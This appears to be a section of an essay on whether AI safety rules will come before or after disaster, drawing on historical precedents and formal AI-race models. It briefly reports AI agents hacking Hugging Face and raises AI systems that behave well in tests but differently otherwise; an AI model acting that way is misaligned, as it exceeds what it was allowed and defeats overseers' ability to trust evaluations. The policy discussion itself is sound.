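Most of the rules in the table followed visible harm, such as crushed brakemen or oil on a beach, and drug regulation developed similarly. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a post on the Third Bit blog, describes how thalidomide, prescribed for morning sickness, harmed at least 10,000 children, many of them born without limbs. The United States was spared because Frances Kelsey, an American official, had refused to approve the drug. Congress still tightened the country's drug law in 1962, so a disaster abroad can be enough to bring about a rule.

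There may be no such lesson with AI. A participant in the online discussion described in the first section compared advanced AI to a trapdoor. Chemists who made unstable explosives could go on to find better ones, but after a bad enough AI failure nobody would get another try.

Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons although nobody had set one off without permission. Both measures were cheap compared with the possible harm, and few had to carry them out: a handful of producers for the Protocol and one chain of command for the locks. AI also has few leading developers, but slowing them all down would cost much more than the locks did.

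Climate change is a less hopeful precedent. An article in the energy-policy magazine Resources (2026) notes that AI, like climate change, poses a global risk that could be irreversible, and that no AI company has an incentive to slow down alone. The main difference is timing, because some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years, whereas the worst climate risks are decades away. Economists have long recommended carbon prices, but Congress has not adopted them. The article expresses hope that Anthropic's Mythos model, which could disrupt power grids and banks, will serve as a warning. There was another warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the federal government's main response so far has been a voluntary accord.

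A warning can also produce the wrong rule. An essay comparing AI with early electricity describes a series of deaths from overhead wires in New York in the 1880s. Its two authors have no training in history and expect that it contains mistakes. The city sensibly had the wires buried. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, used the deaths to argue for a ban on alternating current, his competitors' system, although it was no more dangerous in itself. He failed, but an AI company could likewise seek a ban on a rival's design after an accident involving it.

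### Would the fear of ruin make developers careful?

Ethyl could put lead into the air of American cities and stay in business. A developer that lost control of a powerful AI system might be among the victims, which gives it a reason to be careful that Ethyl never had. Several formal models of AI races include this incentive and find that it is not always enough to make developers choose caution.

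In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

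Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and its system is then *ε* more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2.

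| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 45% |

In this model, a disaster ruins every team, but teams still take risks when they have many rivals or hate losing to them. Knowing each other's ability increases the risk, because a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

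Each team in that model makes one choice, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms always race when the danger is low, and they keep pace with the research when it is high, even without a government. In between, either outcome can last, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

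Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 30 per cent a year, that keeping pace with the research would cut this to 20 per cent, and that the risk from racing is the same however far ahead of the research they get. The firms do better by slowing down together if the chance of disaster while racing is above about 10 per cent a year, because the risk then outweighs the growth they give up. A firm that believes the chance is 1 per cent would rather race, so a disagreement about the danger can start a race even if the more worried firm is right.

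Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other notices. In the table above, knowing other teams' ability raised the risk, but those teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Real developers release new AI models several times a year and watch one another closely, so openness is more likely to help than the one-choice model implies.

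Trust matters in the middle range, and Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much is necessary. In an invented example, two careful developers each get a payoff of 8, and two careless ones each get 4. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the careless one gets 7. Being careful is then the better choice only if a developer thinks the chance that its rival will also be careful is above 75 per cent. If fear of ruin lowers the value of joint carelessness from 4 to 2, that threshold falls to 50 per cent, which makes cooperation easier but does not guarantee it.

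The three developers in Gan's model also share the risk of catastrophe, but they still finish in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule on how much computing goes into capability research. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down partway rather than cancelling out its restraint by speeding up, but the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

People also behave differently when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies, but Boeing hurried the 737 MAX after Airbus took the lead.

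*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between developers who can skip safety steps to go faster, at some risk of a disaster that falls on them alone. A follow-up, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), finds that regulation is necessary only for certain combinations of speed and risk, where developers choose to be unsafe even though everyone would be better off if they were safe. Outside those conditions, punishing all unsafe development can hold back useful innovation.

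### Checking compliance, at home and abroad

Alignment is much harder to check than a railroad coupler, which an inspector could test by pushing two cars together. As Askell and colleagues point out, even experts struggle to predict how a neural network will fail, and nobody can try every possible input. Aviation engineers can calculate risk from the failure rates of an airliner's parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI systems will increasingly outgrow people's ability to judge their work.

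A rule can instead require something inspectors can check, such as a filter, a pause or the share of computing devoted to safety research. This may not improve safety much. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety, five times the usual share, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The common rule on capability research lowers it to 4 per cent, but developers then take almost four times as long to reach the same goal. Test results may also mislead inspectors. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to cheat, whereas an AI system might learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it.

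Voluntary schemes work better with a regulator behind them. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Most experts consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can punish plants that ignore it. The White House accord on AI has no such backing, and Gan argues that it won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

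Foreign developers are a harder problem, because no regulator has authority over all of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models two economies in a race, where each cares about its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In the model, an economy that pauses alone loses ground, so both cut alignment to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that neither side values avoiding a disaster. The United States did value avoiding one when it put locks on its nuclear weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

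The cases of CFCs and oil tankers offer two substitutes for a world regulator: trade limits on countries outside a treaty, and market-access rules such as the European Union's AI Act. These work on companies that want to sell abroad, but not on a government that builds AI for its own army or intelligence service. For those systems, the locks on nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, and they suggest that a state will adopt a safeguard on its own if doing so barely reduces readiness.

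### Is AI development a race at all?

Scott Alexander, the blogger who expects safety rules to cost little, also questions whether AI is a race. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers. A few inventors got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI would be like that only if it suddenly began to improve itself very fast. Nobody would then have time to correct a misaligned system, so alignment would matter most in the one situation where winning the race also mattered.

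His argument is a good reply to people who say that AI is an ordinary technology and also that any delay would be fatal. It weakens the case against a national rule, because a country that falls two years behind can usually catch up. The objection is weaker for the individual firms in premise 2. Boeing and Airbus had no finish line either, and Boeing still cut corners to avoid losing customers. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead without ever finishing.

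### Cases that left no records

The cases behind the argument probably make safer designs look more successful than they were. Historians write about technologies that led to lawsuits, hearings or disasters, and a safer design that a firm tested and quietly dropped leaves few records. Inventors had taken out more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887, and most of the designs disappeared without a historian asking whether any was safer than Janney's.

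The record also leaves out successes that nobody opposed, because there was no campaign to describe, so it may exaggerate how often a law was necessary. Suppose that of 100 safer designs, 20 win through a law, 20 win without one and 60 fail. If historians record all of the first group, a quarter of the second and a twentieth of the third, they will know of 28 designs, of which 25 won. The recorded success rate will be 89 per cent, when the true rate is 40, and laws will seem to account for 80 per cent of the successes, when they account for half.

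Some apparent cases of restraint may have nothing to do with safety. In a comment on a collection of delayed or abandoned technologies, Gietelink Oldenziel doubted the explanation that electric cars lost to gasoline cars because buyers found gasoline engines more masculine. Batteries were not good enough until recently. A historian who counts such a case as a choice will overestimate how much people can steer technology.

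Missing records weaken the premise that firms seldom pay for safety alone more than they weaken the other three, because a firm that paid for safety alone without a dispute had little reason to leave a record.
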